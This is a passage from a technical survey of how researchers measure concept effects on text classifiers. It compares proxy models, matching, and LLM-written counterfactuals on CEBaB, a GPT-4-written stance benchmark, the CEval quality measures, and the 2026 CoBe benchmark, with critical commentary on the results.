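The proxy gets information about the change only from the pasted slice, so training encourages it to store its information about the food there. A small additional objective trains classifiers to predict each concept's label from its slice.

#### What the edit pairs added

Wu and colleagues trained proxies on two kinds of pairs. Human edits from CEBaB's training set gave 19,684 pairs, counting both directions. The cheaper kind pairs existing reviews whose labels agree on every concept but one, as Approx does. The researchers sampled 74,574 of these from only 1,755 texts. The table gives the errors for BERT with five classes, along with several controls:

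| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier score on each distance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner with human edits added | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Proxy with artificial word, sampled pairs | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy with artificial word, human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Proxy with internal swap, human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Average effect in the human-edited pairs | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
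| Random training review as stand-in | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Proxy with random weights | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The first row combines the best results of three methods, so the proxy's lead over any single method is larger than the table shows. Proxies with internal swaps did about as well on the other explained models, with L2 errors of 0.47 for RoBERTa, 0.41 for GPT-2 and 0.54 for the LSTM.

S-Learner barely improved with the human edits (without them, it scored 0.74, 0.63 and 0.54). Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxies improved because of the counterfactual objective rather than the extra data. S-Learner is a weak test of this, because a regression on four labels has so few parameters that it had probably learned all it could from the original data. Wu and colleagues also removed the counterfactual objective from the internal-swap proxy and kept the rest of its training. The L2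 error rose from 0.45 to 0.79, which supports their conclusion, although a proxy that never learned to respond to swaps would not be expected to give good estimates.

More surprisingly, the average-effect explainer has an L2 error of 0.80, almost as high as CONEXP's 0.82. It measures the average effect of each change on real edit pairs and gives that answer for every review, so confounding between the concepts should not be a problem, whereas CONEXP compares groups of different reviews. This fits the two-class task, where most of CONEXP's error also seemed to come from giving every review the same answer. Wu and colleagues also tried averages of the readers' star ratings in place of BERT's outputs. This version uses no information about the model it is explaining, but it scored about the same, at 0.81, 0.69 and 0.62.

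#### A cosine distance of 0.5 is easy to get

A random review, chosen without looking at its labels and used as the counterfactual, gives a better cosine distance than any method from 2022. So does a proxy with random weights, even though it is useless for predicting ratings. This is probably because both estimates, like the reference effect, subtract the explained model's output for the original review.

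In the earlier example of a model that goes from four stars to two, an estimate of one star had a cosine distance of 0.5, because the estimate and the reference effect share the drop in the probability of four stars. A network that gives every rating a probability of 20% would get 0.21. Approx benefits from this shared drop less often, because its stand-in has three labels in common with the original and so often has the same rating. The estimated effect is then close to zero and points in an almost random direction.

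For methods of this form, a useful explanation should therefore have a cosine distance well below 0.5. Comparing it with the random explainer's 1.00 is too generous. The proxy trained on sampled pairs has a distance of 0.46, only slightly better than a network with random weights. The proxies trained on human edits are clearly better, and their much lower L2 errors are harder to get by chance.

Even for the proxy trained on sampled pairs, the researchers used human edits to decide when to stop training. They stopped when the cosine distance on the development set no longer improved, and that set's reference effects come from human edits. Someone without human edits would need another way to decide when to stop.

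#### What a proxy explains

A proxy predicts the explained model's behaviour but doesn't show how that model works inside. The separate slices for food and service exist only in the trained proxy. When Wu and colleagues made the same swaps in BERT itself, with no further training, the errors were 0.80, 0.86 and 0.76.

They suggest using the proxy in place of the original model, since it predicts ratings about as well (a macro-F1 of 0.69 against BERT's 0.70). Explanations from proxies are also more accurate for the proxies' own predictions than for the original model's. With internal swaps and human edits, the L2 error for RoBERTa's proxy was 0.37 on its own predictions and 0.47 on RoBERTa's. But the slices don't separate the concepts completely. In a review that mentioned a friendly waiter and delicious pasta, the service slice also responded to "delicious". Setting the food slice to "unknown"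 weakened the correlation between the food label and the predicted rating by 57.5%, but also affected the correlations for other concepts.

The main practical drawback is that every explained model needs its own proxy, so comparing ten hiring models for gender bias requires training ten proxies. Wu and colleagues' method also initializes each proxy with the explained model's weights, which outsiders often don't have.

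### Having a language model rewrite the text

The same study included a simpler method that requires no training. GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator from 2020, receives six human edits that made the desired change and edits a new review in the same way. The explained model then runs on the result. For RoBERTa, the three distances were 0.48, 0.39 and 0.28, almost the same as for the internal-swap proxy (0.47, 0.39 and 0.29). For the LSTM, the method beat that proxy on all three. About 4,000 rewrites cost roughly $50, or just over a cent each, compared with the 25 cents that CEBaB's crowdworkers received per edit.

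Using sampled pairs instead of human edits as the examples in the prompt raised the L2 error for the LSTM from 0.49 to 0.76. GPT-3 followed the pattern of the sampled pairs, in which the second text need not resemble the first. When prompted to rewrite a couple's disappointed review of a celebrity chef's restaurant to praise the service, it returned one short sentence that left out the chef, the couple and the cost.

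Gat and colleagues made rewriting their main approach in 2023 and used ChatGPT, which could follow the instruction without examples. The prompt specifies which concept to change and which to keep, based on the causal graph. When changing the food in a CEBaB review, the rewrite must preserve service, ambiance and noise, because these may share causes with the food. The star rating must be free to change, because the concepts affect it.

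When a concept has mediators, researchers must choose between measuring its direct effect and its total effect. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes to a doctor about a severe cough and a sore throat, where the cough may have caused the sore throat. To measure the direct effect of the cough on a diagnostic model, they prompt GPT-4 to make the cough milder and leave the throat as it is. To measure the total effect, they add to the prompt that the cough could also affect the throat. They show two sample rewrites for the total effect, one that largely keeps the sore throat and one that makes it much milder. Both outcomes are possible, but the average effect is correct only if they occur in the right proportions, and GPT-4's rewrites may not reflect how often a milder cough means a milder sore throat. Gat and colleagues leave this problem open.

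#### How well rewriting worked

Gat and colleagues tested three ways of writing counterfactuals on CEBaB: ChatGPT without examples, ChatGPT with three examples, and T5, a much smaller model, trained on CEBaB's human edits. They explained BERT, RoBERTa, the smaller DistilBERT, and two versions of Meta's Llama-2 prompted to rate reviews. The table averages results over the three distances and the five explained models. It also includes methods that use existing reviews, and its last column averages the model's output over ten texts instead of using one.

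| Source of the counterfactual | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with a trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the wanted concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting a review works far better than choosing an existing one. For BERT, a single rewrite from ChatGPT without examples scored 0.47, 0.35 and 0.25, nearly the same as the best proxy's 0.45, 0.35 and 0.24. The two studies average over pairs differently, so small differences mean little. ChatGPT reached these scores without training on the explained model's outputs or on human edits, and the same rewrites can be used to explain any number of models.

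A rewrite keeps the restaurant, the dishes and most of the wording of a review, all of which change when another diner's review is used instead. CEBaB also suits rewriting because crowdworkers and language models both tend to change as little of the text as possible. *LIBERTy* gives this as a reason why rewriting did much worse when the reference effects came from a specified causal model.

#### Random reviews and Approx

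The last two rows of the table have similar cosine distances, so matching on the other concepts doesn't seem to be important for every distance measure. A random review with the wanted food label can be about good or bad service, but its cosine distance for BERT is 0.62, compared with 0.58 for Approx. For the larger Llama-2 model, the distances are 0.55 and 0.54. Much of the agreement in direction again probably comes from subtracting the same original output.

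Matching on all four concepts helps more with L2, where Approx scores 0.81 for BERT and the random review scores 0.96. Wu and colleagues' completely random reviews did better than that random review on both distances (0.84 and 0.53), even though they didn't need to have the right value for any concept. The studies trained BERT and averaged the errors differently, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap.

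#### The influence of CEBaB's own editors

The three generators ranked higher the more human edits they were given. T5 was trained on thousands, ChatGPT with examples was given three at a time, and ChatGPT without examples was given none. Gat and colleagues conclude that a small trained model is the better choice when human edits are available.

T5 could also have an advantage because CEBaB's training and test sets can contain edits by the same crowdworkers. T5 could learn how harshly these workers complain about food, or how they usually add a remark about noise, and use those habits to predict the edited texts used to compute the reference effects. The proxies trained on human edits could learn the same habits. This would lower the error on CEBaB without better predicting what the original diner would have written after a worse meal. A test on edits by workers who do not appear in the training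 set would show how much this matters.

The advantage can't be very large, though, because ChatGPT without examples scored 0.32, much closer to T5's 0.28 than to the best matching method's 0.52. Familiarity with the workers may affect which generator ranks first, but it does not explain why rewriting beats matching.

### Training an encoder to find the closest review

Rewriting was slow in 2023. Gat and colleagues needed 245 seconds to explain 100 reviews with ChatGPT and 84 with T5, compared with 0.27 seconds for their alternative. It uses an encoder $\phi$, which turns each text into a vector, and picks the review whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the original's:

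$$m(x)=\arg\max_{x'\in D_{C=c'}} s\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

Here $D_{C=c'}$ contains only reviews with the wanted concept value, and $s$ is the cosine similarity. An ordinary encoder looks for texts on similar subjects, or with similar wording, which is not quite what an explanation needs. Gat and colleagues therefore trained theirs to rank four sets of texts. For the invented review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", and a change to good service, their examples are, from most to least similar:

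| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals, $X_{\text{CF}}$ | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." |
| Matches, $X_{\text{M}}$ | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
| Misspecified counterfactuals, $X_{\neg\text{CF}}$ | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| Misspecified matches, $X_{\neg\text{M}}$ | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

ChatGPT writes the counterfactuals. A match is an existing review with the right labels, and a misspecified match is one with the wrong labels. A misspecified counterfactual edits the wrong concept, in this case the decor. It shares most of its words with the original, so an ordinary encoder would rank it above the pizza review, even though the pizza review has the right labels.

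Training uses a contrastive loss, which is low when the texts in a set $X_+$ are more similar to the original than those in a set $X_-$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,X_+,X_-)=-\log\frac{\sum_{x_+}e^{s(x,x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{x_+}e^{s(x,x_+)/\tau}+\sum_{x_-}e^{s(x,x_-)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.1, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss. If the counterfactual has a similarity of 0.9 and the match has 0.7, the loss is 0.13. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is 2.13. The full objective is the sum of six of these losses, one for each pair of sets, with the set that should rank higher as $X_+$.

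The encoder's combined error of 0.52 is better than Approx's 0.58, but the elaborate objective contributes little to the improvement. Gat and colleagues removed one set at a time, and then all of ChatGPT's texts at once. With ordinary reviews to choose from, every version had an L2 error between 0.65 and 0.67, including 0.65 for the full version and 0.66 for the one trained without any generated text. The encoder also did equally well when ChatGPT, rather than people, supplied the concept labels for training.

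The objective matters more when the candidates include edited texts. When the researchers added edits of the wrong concept to the candidates, the full encoder had an L2 error of 0.70, compared with 0.83 for a version not trained to avoid such edits. Few real collections of reviews contain such near-copies. In ordinary use, the number of available reviews seems to be a bigger limit than the encoder, since the best match among several hundred restaurant reviews may still be quite different from the original.

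### Averaging over several texts

Every method in Gat and colleagues' comparison improved when they used ten texts instead of one. With $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_K$ for the texts, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}N(\tilde{x}_i)-N(x)$$

Suppose each text's output differs from the right answer by a fixed bias plus random variation with variance $\sigma^2$. If the variations are independent, averaging over $K$ texts reduces their variance to $\sigma^2/K$ and leaves the bias unchanged. Random reviews vary a lot, and averaging over them lowers the error from 0.66 to 0.54. ChatGPT's rewrites of the same review are presumably much more alike, and averaging over those generated without examples lowers the error only from 0.32 to 0.29.

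For matching, a larger $K$ also means accepting less similar reviews. When the researchers explained DistilBERT with the trained encoder, the L2 error was lowest at about 20 reviews and rose back to its starting level by about 100. They used ten reviews throughout, without tuning the number for each method.

Averaging also accounts for much of what the proxy learned from sampled pairs. During training, the same kind of review appears with many different stand-ins, and cross-entropy is lowest when the proxy predicts the average of the explained model's outputs for them. Approx can average these outputs directly, with no training beyond the concept classifiers. For BERT, it scored 0.81, 0.58 and 0.45 with one stand-in and 0.68, 0.48 and 0.43 with ten, compared with 0.63, 0.46 and 0.39 for the trained proxy. Using ten stand-ins therefore achieved most of the proxy's improvement on the first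 two scores and a third of it on the last.

Some of the gain has little to do with finding a better counterfactual. Ten random reviews with the wanted concept value scored 0.78, 0.51 and 0.47 for BERT, close to the 0.81, 0.52 and 0.55 of the proxy with random weights. Averaging avoids large L2 errors, as it did for S-Learner, but can also make different concepts look more alike, so an average of unsuitable texts may have a fairly low error and still explain the model poorly.

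### A theorem about the order of effects

Gat and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for counterfactual texts. It is based on order-faithfulness, which requires a method to rank the average effects of two changes correctly. They proved that methods that approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement, but a method that uses only observed data fails it for some explained model after a small change to the process that generates the texts.

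The first part depends on how they define an approximate counterfactual. If $x_{C=c'}$ is the true counterfactual and $\tilde{x}$ the approximation, the definition requires

$$N(\tilde{x})=N(x_{C=c'})+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=0$$

If the errors $\varepsilon$ average to zero, the average estimate equals the average concept effect, and the estimates for any two changes have the same order as the true effects. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from this assumption.

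The second part concerns any method that calculates its answer from the observed texts, the model's outputs for them and the labels for the concept. The proof adds a hidden factor that always occurs together with one value of a concept. Suppose, for example, that diners who complain about the service always write in capitals, and nobody else does. In one model, changing the service from bad to good has a true effect of 1.0 star, and the same change in the food has a true effect of 0.7 stars. A second model starts from the same ratings but adds 0.6 stars for a complaint about service and subtracts 0.6 stars for capitals.

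On every observed review, the two adjustments cancel and the models give the same rating. A method that sees only this data must give the same explanation for both. But if someone turns the complaint into praise and leaves the capitals, the second model loses the bonus of 0.6 and keeps the penalty. Its service effect is 0.4 stars, which is less than its food effect of 0.7, so any method that ranked the first model's effects correctly gets the second model's wrong. (In Gat and colleagues' printed proof, the two adjustments have the opposite signs, which would raise the service effect to 1.6 and leave the order unchanged. Swapping the signs repairs the proof.)

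This example shows that a non-causal method can fail, but not how often it fails on real models. It also requires a perfect link between capitals and complaints, and a model with two adjustments that cancel exactly.

The theorem isn't clearly a reason to prefer matching either. A stand-in is an observed text, so a matching method also relies on the model's outputs for observed texts. In the example, every review that praises the service is in lower case. Matching would therefore estimate an effect of 1.0 and get the order wrong, because its errors don't average to zero. Only rewriting can produce a review that praises the service in capitals, since that combination never occurs in the data.

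Experiments are needed to tell whether rewriting meets the assumption. If a language model writes harsher complaints about service than a diner would, the errors for service will all be in the same direction, and averaging over more rewrites won't remove the bias. A bias of 0.2 stars for service alone would rank a true service effect of 0.9 above a food effect of 1.0. The same bias for every concept would not change the order, so the assumption is stronger than necessary. Low errors on CEBaB make a very large bias unlikely there, but Gat and colleagues report average absolute distances, which don't show whether the errors cancel.

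### Scores on CEBaB since 2023

Two methods from 2024 were designed to work without counterfactual texts. Both were tested on CEBaB, but neither set of error scores is directly comparable with the earlier ones.

*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, by Pirmin Lemberger and Antoine Saillenfest, edits the activations instead. Like INLP, the method finds the part of BERT's activation vector that a linear classifier could use to identify a concept. It then replaces this part, which INLP deletes, with a linear regression's prediction from the rest of the vector. Each value of the concept has its own regression, so the method, unlike erasure, can represent a change from good food to bad food.

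Abraham and colleagues had suggested that a version of INLP with access to the wanted value might clearly beat Approx. This method is close to that version. It beat Approx on L2 (0.71 against 0.81) and norm difference (0.41 against 0.49), but its cosine distance was slightly worse (0.87 against 0.83). These scores are for explanations of a linear classifier on top of a fine-tuned BERT. Approx's cosine distance was 0.61 for the original BERT classifier, so scores for the two classifiers can't be ranked together.

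Lemberger and Saillenfest also compared the average effects, in stars, with those from the human edits:

| Concept | Negative to positive, human edits | Negative to positive, estimate | Complaint removed, human edits | Complaint removed, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

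They call the estimates well aligned, but the estimated effect of turning bad service into good is too large by almost half. The method still ranks the four concepts correctly for that kind of change, but for removing a complaint it ranks ambiance first instead of third. Gat and colleagues' theorem assumes that the errors for individual reviews cancel out in the average, and for several of these changes they clearly do not.

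*MCCE*, by Jifan Gao and Guanhua Chen, addresses concepts that nobody has labelled. If price affects the rating and the data have no label for it, a regression on the other labels can give them some of the credit for price. *MCCE* adds "pseudo-concepts" to the regression, which are combinations of the explained model's activations from which the method has removed everything that the known labels can predict linearly. With $H$ for the activations and $C$ for the table of known labels, they are

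$$\big(I-C(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}\big)H$$

The researchers tested this by hiding one or two of CEBaB's four concepts from the explanation methods. For BERT, the errors (L2, cosine and norm difference) were:

| Method | One concept hidden | Two concepts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approx | 1.52, 0.75, 0.88 | 1.52, 0.75, 0.88 |
| S-Learner | 1.10, 0.60, 0.72 | 1.29, 0.64, 0.78 |
| Causal Proxy Model | 0.98, 0.56, 0.64 | 1.01, 0.60, 0.65 |
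| *MCCE* | 0.99, 0.57, 0.68 | 1.02, 0.56, 0.66 |

Approx's L2 error of 1.52 exceeds 1.41, the maximum possible if the outputs were probabilities. Gao and Chen probably used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, so the errors can be meaningfully compared only within this table. Unlike the original, their S-Learner subtracts the explained model's own output for the review instead of the regression's prediction for it.

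*MCCE* and the proxy perform almost equally well, though *MCCE* has a small advantage on cosine when two concepts are missing. *MCCE* is more practical for a subject without edited texts because, unlike the proxy, it did not need human edits for training. But it also has to be fitted separately to each explained model, and Gao and Chen did not compare it with rewriting by a language model, the strongest approach on CEBaB a year earlier.

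## Language models as writers of the test texts, 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 study *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat and colleagues found that on CEBaB, explanations based on ChatGPT's rewrites came much closer to the effects measured with human edits than explanations based on existing reviews did. If a language model can replace human editors this well, it could also write the counterfactuals that explanations are tested against, and researchers could test explanations on a new subject without paying for edits. Gat and colleagues tried this in the same study.

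### A benchmark written by GPT-4

The benchmark's task is stance detection, deciding whether a tweet supports, opposes or is neutral about a subject. Gat and colleagues took 4,000 tweets from a 2016 collection in which people had already labelled the stances. The tweets are divided equally between abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. The explanation methods must estimate the effects of three concepts that describe the writer: age (teenage, elderly or unknown), gender (female, male or unknown) and job (farmer, professor or unknown).

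Few tweets reveal their writer's age, gender or job, so the researchers first had GPT-4 add these details. They drew a profile for each tweet, such as a teenage girl with an unknown job, and prompted GPT-4 to edit the tweet to sound as if this person had written it. They chose the profiles to correlate with stance. About 66% of the farmers' tweets were edited from tweets that opposed their subject, compared with 25% of the professors' tweets.

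The researchers write that they left 30% of the tweets unedited, but their own counts contradict this. Only 8.4% of the tweets have both an unknown age and an unknown job, so no more than that can lack a profile. GPT-4 therefore seems to have written more than nine in ten of the "original" tweets as well.

For each of the 500 test tweets, GPT-4 then wrote six counterfactuals, one for every other value of the three concepts. In the published example, a teenage girl's tweet opens with "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". To make her a farmer, GPT-4 moved the incident she describes to "out in the fields", but it also changed the opening to "Gosh". This seems to have removed a sign of her age, though she was still supposed to be a teenager. The prompt included the writer's original profile and the change to make, but no instruction to keep everything else the same.

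Gat and colleagues report no human check of these pairs, whereas five people validated each CEBaB edit. GPT-4 also gave each tweet it edited a new stance label, and it labelled 64.8% of them neutral, while people had labelled 25.5% of the originals neutral. Of the tweets that originally opposed their subject, GPT-4 labelled 58% neutral after editing. Either the editing removed many of the opinions, or GPT-4 labelled many tweets neutral that still expressed one. Reading a sample of the edited tweets would probably show which.

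#### Whether the methods ranked as on CEBaB

The researchers explained two models, a RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's labels and a DistilBERT trained on the human labels of the original tweets. The table gives the L2 error, cosine distance and norm difference when each method used one text:

| Source of the counterfactual | Model trained on GPT-4's labels | Model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
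| ChatGPT's rewrite | 0.22, 0.74, 0.16 | 0.36, 0.65, 0.30 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.46, 0.84, 0.36 | 0.71, 0.74, 0.60 |
| Approx | 0.54, 0.87, 0.43 | 0.73, 0.75, 0.60 |
| Random tweet with the wanted value | 0.57, 0.85, 0.45 | 0.85, 0.77, 0.71 |

The methods rank in the same order as on CEBaB, with rewriting far ahead and the trained encoder second. The printed overall average for Approx is 0.66, the same as for the random tweet, but Approx's individual scores average 0.62. The matching methods have nearly the same cosine distance, so their ranking depends almost entirely on the size of their estimates.

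ChatGPT's cosine distances are surprisingly high, given that it received almost the same prompt as GPT-4. Its distance from GPT-4's edits here is about twice its distance from the human edits on CEBaB, which was 0.35 for BERT. The most likely reason is that the writer's profile often has little effect on the predicted stance, so the direction of the reference effect is mostly due to chance. Averaging over ten rewrites lowered the distances only to 0.68 and 0.61.

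### When similar models write the answers and the explanations

Two OpenAI models with nearly the same instructions may share habits, and a benchmark can't detect an error that appears in both the answer and the explanation. Let $t$ be the explained model's output on the true counterfactual text. On the answer key's text the output is $t+b_K+\varepsilon_K$, where $b_K$ is a consistent bias and $\varepsilon_K$ is random variation. On the explainer's text it is $t+b_E+\varepsilon_E$. The original's output cancels, so the measured error is

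$$(b_E-b_K)+(\varepsilon_E-\varepsilon_K)$$

If the two biases are equal, they cancel out in the score. Suppose that changing a professor into a farmer really lowers the probability of "support" by 0.1, but both language models write such exaggerated farmers that the probability falls by 0.3. The rewriting method then gets an error of 0, while a method that correctly estimates the drop as 0.1 gets an error of 0.2.

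The published scores give mixed evidence about how much ChatGPT benefits from sharing habits with the model that wrote the test texts. ChatGPT's L2 error is about half the trained encoder's on the tweets and about 64% of it on CEBaB, where people wrote the answers. Shared habits would widen ChatGPT's lead on the tweets, but so would the design of the test. The researchers let the matching methods choose only from tweets about other subjects, so the stand-in for a tweet about abortion might be about climate change. But on cosine distance, ChatGPT's lead is much smaller on the tweets than on CEBaB. A few hundred human edits of the same tweets would help separate the two explanations, because ChatGPT's lead should shrink against human answers if it comes from shared habits.

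The circularity doesn't overturn the main ranking, since rewriting also beat matching on CEBaB. It matters more for close comparisons, such as those between two language models that write counterfactuals. The model whose style is closer to GPT-4's could win without giving better explanations.

Letting one model write both texts of a pair can also make the reference effects more accurate. Suppose the explained model gives polished writing a slightly higher score. If a person wrote the original and GPT-4 wrote the counterfactual, every reference effect would include that difference in score, which mostly cancels when GPT-4 writes both. The stance benchmark has this advantage over a benchmark that pairs human originals with generated edits, though its tweets are less natural as a result.

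### What the usual quality measures check

Most studies of generated counterfactuals evaluate the texts themselves, not the concept effects that researchers calculate from them. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) brought the common measures together and applied them to film reviews and natural language inference. It defines a counterfactual as a slightly edited text that changes the classifier's prediction, whereas in CEBaB the editor changes a concept and the prediction may or may not change.

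Their main measures were:

- **Flip rate:** the share of edited texts for which the classifier predicts a different label.
- **Distance:** the edit distance from the original, counted in words or word pieces and not divided by length. They counted this only for edits that flipped the prediction.
- **Perplexity:** how unpredictable the text is to GPT-2. For a text of $n$ tokens $z_1,\dots,z_n$, it is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\log p(z_i\mid z_{<i})\right)$. A perplexity of 50 means that GPT-2 was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely tokens.
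- **Text quality:** ChatGPT's scores from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesiveness and fluency, averaged here.

The study used 488 film reviews for which both crowdworkers and experts had already written edits, from the collections of Kaushik and colleagues and Gardner and colleagues. A BERT classifier with 89% accuracy made the predictions. Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, received one example in its prompt. MICE masks the words the classifier is most sensitive to and fills the gaps until the prediction flips. CREST works similarly, but trains a separate model to choose the words. GBDA is an adversarial attack that searches for any readable change that fools the classifier.

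| Writer | Flip rate | Distance | Perplexity | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.85 | 25.0 | 52.4 | 2.93 |
| Experts | 0.81 | 29.3 | 56.2 | 2.96 |
| Llama-2 | 0.70 | 73.9 | 41.3 | 3.14 |
| MICE | 1.00 | 38.5 | 62.1 | 2.77 |
| CREST | 0.71 | 70.5 | 44.7 | 2.27 |
| GBDA | 0.97 | 46.1 | 84.1 | 2.30 |

Llama-2 wrote the most fluent texts by both measures but changed almost three times as much as the crowdworkers did. On natural language inference, its edits flipped only 39% of the predictions, while human edits flipped 75%. These results are old and newer models would probably do better, but the problems with the measures are less outdated.

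MICE and GBDA flip more of the classifier's predictions than human writers do, although the humans presumably understood the reviews better. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer attribute the human failures to flip predictions to weaknesses in the classifier. A person can write a clearly positive review that the classifier still labels negative, and that review is correct and useful for testing explanations. MICE uses the classifier to decide what to change and when to stop, so its texts can't serve as independent evidence of how the classifier responds to a concept.

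Fluency scores have a similar problem. ChatGPT rated Llama-2's texts above those of both human groups. Mistral-7B, a small open model, did too, but by a very small margin. A lower perplexity than human writing means only that the text is more predictable to a language model. Text by real diners and film reviewers is less predictable, and the model being explained may react to the difference.

People can also edit the same review in quite different ways. The crowdworkers' and experts' versions differ from each other by 38.7 tokens on average, more than either differs from the original.

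#### Other studies from 2023 and 2024

Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, compared several language models on the same two kinds of task. The models wrote fluent texts but struggled to keep the changes small. They did worse on natural language inference than on sentiment, because their edits often left the correct label unchanged. The researchers also added the texts to the training data for classifiers and found a large gap between human and generated edits.

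Nguyen and colleagues then used language models as judges and deliberately gave them wrong labels. The judges strongly tended to agree with whatever label they received, though GPT-4 did so less than the others. GPT-4 also tended to prefer its own texts. The researchers suggest that safety training is the reason, because GPT-4's texts leave out harmful content. If GPT-4 softens hostile opinions when it edits, that could also explain some of the neutral tweets in the stance benchmark, though nobody has tested this.

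Success also depended on the task. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, found language models promising in most of the tasks they tried but weak in relation extraction, which means identifying how two named people, places or organisations are related. An editor has to keep both names while changing the relationship the text expresses. The models were also limited by how well they could do the task themselves. This matters in specialised subjects such as medicine, where a model that can't tell two diseases apart is unlikely to rewrite a patient's symptoms correctly.

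### How a good text can give a wrong effect

A generated text can have the intended concept value, stay close to the original, read well and leave the other labels unchanged, and still produce the wrong reference effect. In the risotto example, both editors made the food negative and left the service unchanged, but the predicted rating fell by 1.25 stars for the bland version and by 1.45 for the inedible one. If a language model always uses the harsher word, the reference effects for food calculated from its edits will be too large, and collecting more of its edits won't correct them.

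Selecting rewritten texts because they change the model's prediction exaggerates a concept's effect. Suppose rewriting reviews to say the food was bad would change a model's prediction in 20% of them. If researchers keep only the rewrites that change the prediction, or have the generator try again until it changes, the prediction changes in 100% of their pairs. They have then measured how easily the generator can change the prediction, which is weak evidence of how much the model normally relies on food.

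A small change does not guarantee a good counterfactual, as CEBaB's Shorebreak pair showed, and some edits need large changes. A low average distance between original and edited texts is therefore much more useful for comparing generators on the same edits than as a standard for each text.

Checking whether an edit left other properties unchanged is a better test of whether it isolates a concept's effect, but it requires a label for each property. *CEval* has no such measure. Gat and colleagues used one when training their encoder on restaurant reviews rewritten by ChatGPT. Classifiers predicted the other concepts in each rewrite, and the researchers discarded rewrites where one had changed. Without this filter, the encoder's L2 error rose from 0.70 to 0.77 when the candidates included edits of the wrong concept, so ChatGPT must have made unwanted changes often enough to increase the error.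 They describe no such filter for the tweets that GPT-4 wrote as the answer key. A filter would still miss changes in unlabeled properties, such as politeness or education.

### Newer generators and causal mistakes

*CoBe*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether language models change the right events when they edit a story. Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues wrote a core set of scenarios by hand, used language models to produce variations, and checked each one themselves. The benchmark's 2,377 scenarios average 38 words and cover subjects from medicine to the arts. The model being tested must rewrite a scenario as it would have read if one event had been different.

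In one scenario, a surgeon sees a fracture on a scan and schedules an operation, and the model must rewrite the text so that he recommends physiotherapy. The fracture should remain, because the surgeon's recommendation didn't cause it. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the scan to show an intact bone, which made physiotherapy a sensible recommendation. In another scenario, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music while driving. One night he drives in silence and clouds roll in. Asked what would have happened if he had played music, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sky would have been clear, although the music doesn't affect the weather.

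The researchers scored a response as correct only if it met every criterion for its scenario. These covered events that should stay the same, events that should change, connecting words such as "because" and "despite", the direction of numerical changes, and unstated background facts. The average accuracy over three ways of phrasing the request was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 55.7% |
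| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.4% |
| Gemma-27B | 48.5% |
| Phi-4 | 43.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 33.6% |

Because the scoring is strict, a model that met each of three independent criteria 82% of the time would get only 55% of the scenarios right, so the leading models of spring 2026 may have handled most individual events correctly. The most common mistake was to change events that did not depend on the edited one. Claude Opus 4.7 was also the judge, which raises the circularity problem again, but it scored its own answers lowest among the three flagship models. Three human experts also rated responses, and Raghavan and colleagues report high agreement with the judge.

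Changing the rest of a text to make an edit plausible is a serious mistake when the text serves as an answer key, because it brings back the correlations that a counterfactual is supposed to remove. If a language model makes the food worse whenever it makes the service worse in a restaurant review, the reference effect for service will include some of the effect of food.

The results don't transfer directly to CEBaB, though. *CoBe* deliberately used everyday requests and left the model to work out which events should change. For a restaurant review, researchers can name the concepts to keep, as Gat and colleagues did in their prompts for ChatGPT. Working out the consequences matters more when researchers want a total effect, which includes effects that pass through mediators. For example, a milder cough may also mean a milder sore throat.

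### Using generated texts to test a model's stated reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and one way to test such an explanation is to have the model write a counterfactual for its own prediction. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) describes three measures for this: how often the model produces a usable text, how often it then gives that text the intended label, and how far the text is from the original. The study takes the second measure both with and without the earlier conversation in the model's context. The test is harder without it, because a model with the intended label in its context may simply repeat that label.

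*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) applied such consistency checks to counterfactuals and two other kinds of explanation. Whether the explanations passed depended on the kind of explanation, the model and the task, and the researchers concluded that people should not trust them in general. Passing shows that the model can predict its own answer to a text it wrote, but not which concept mattered, since a model could pass by writing an entirely different text with the intended label.

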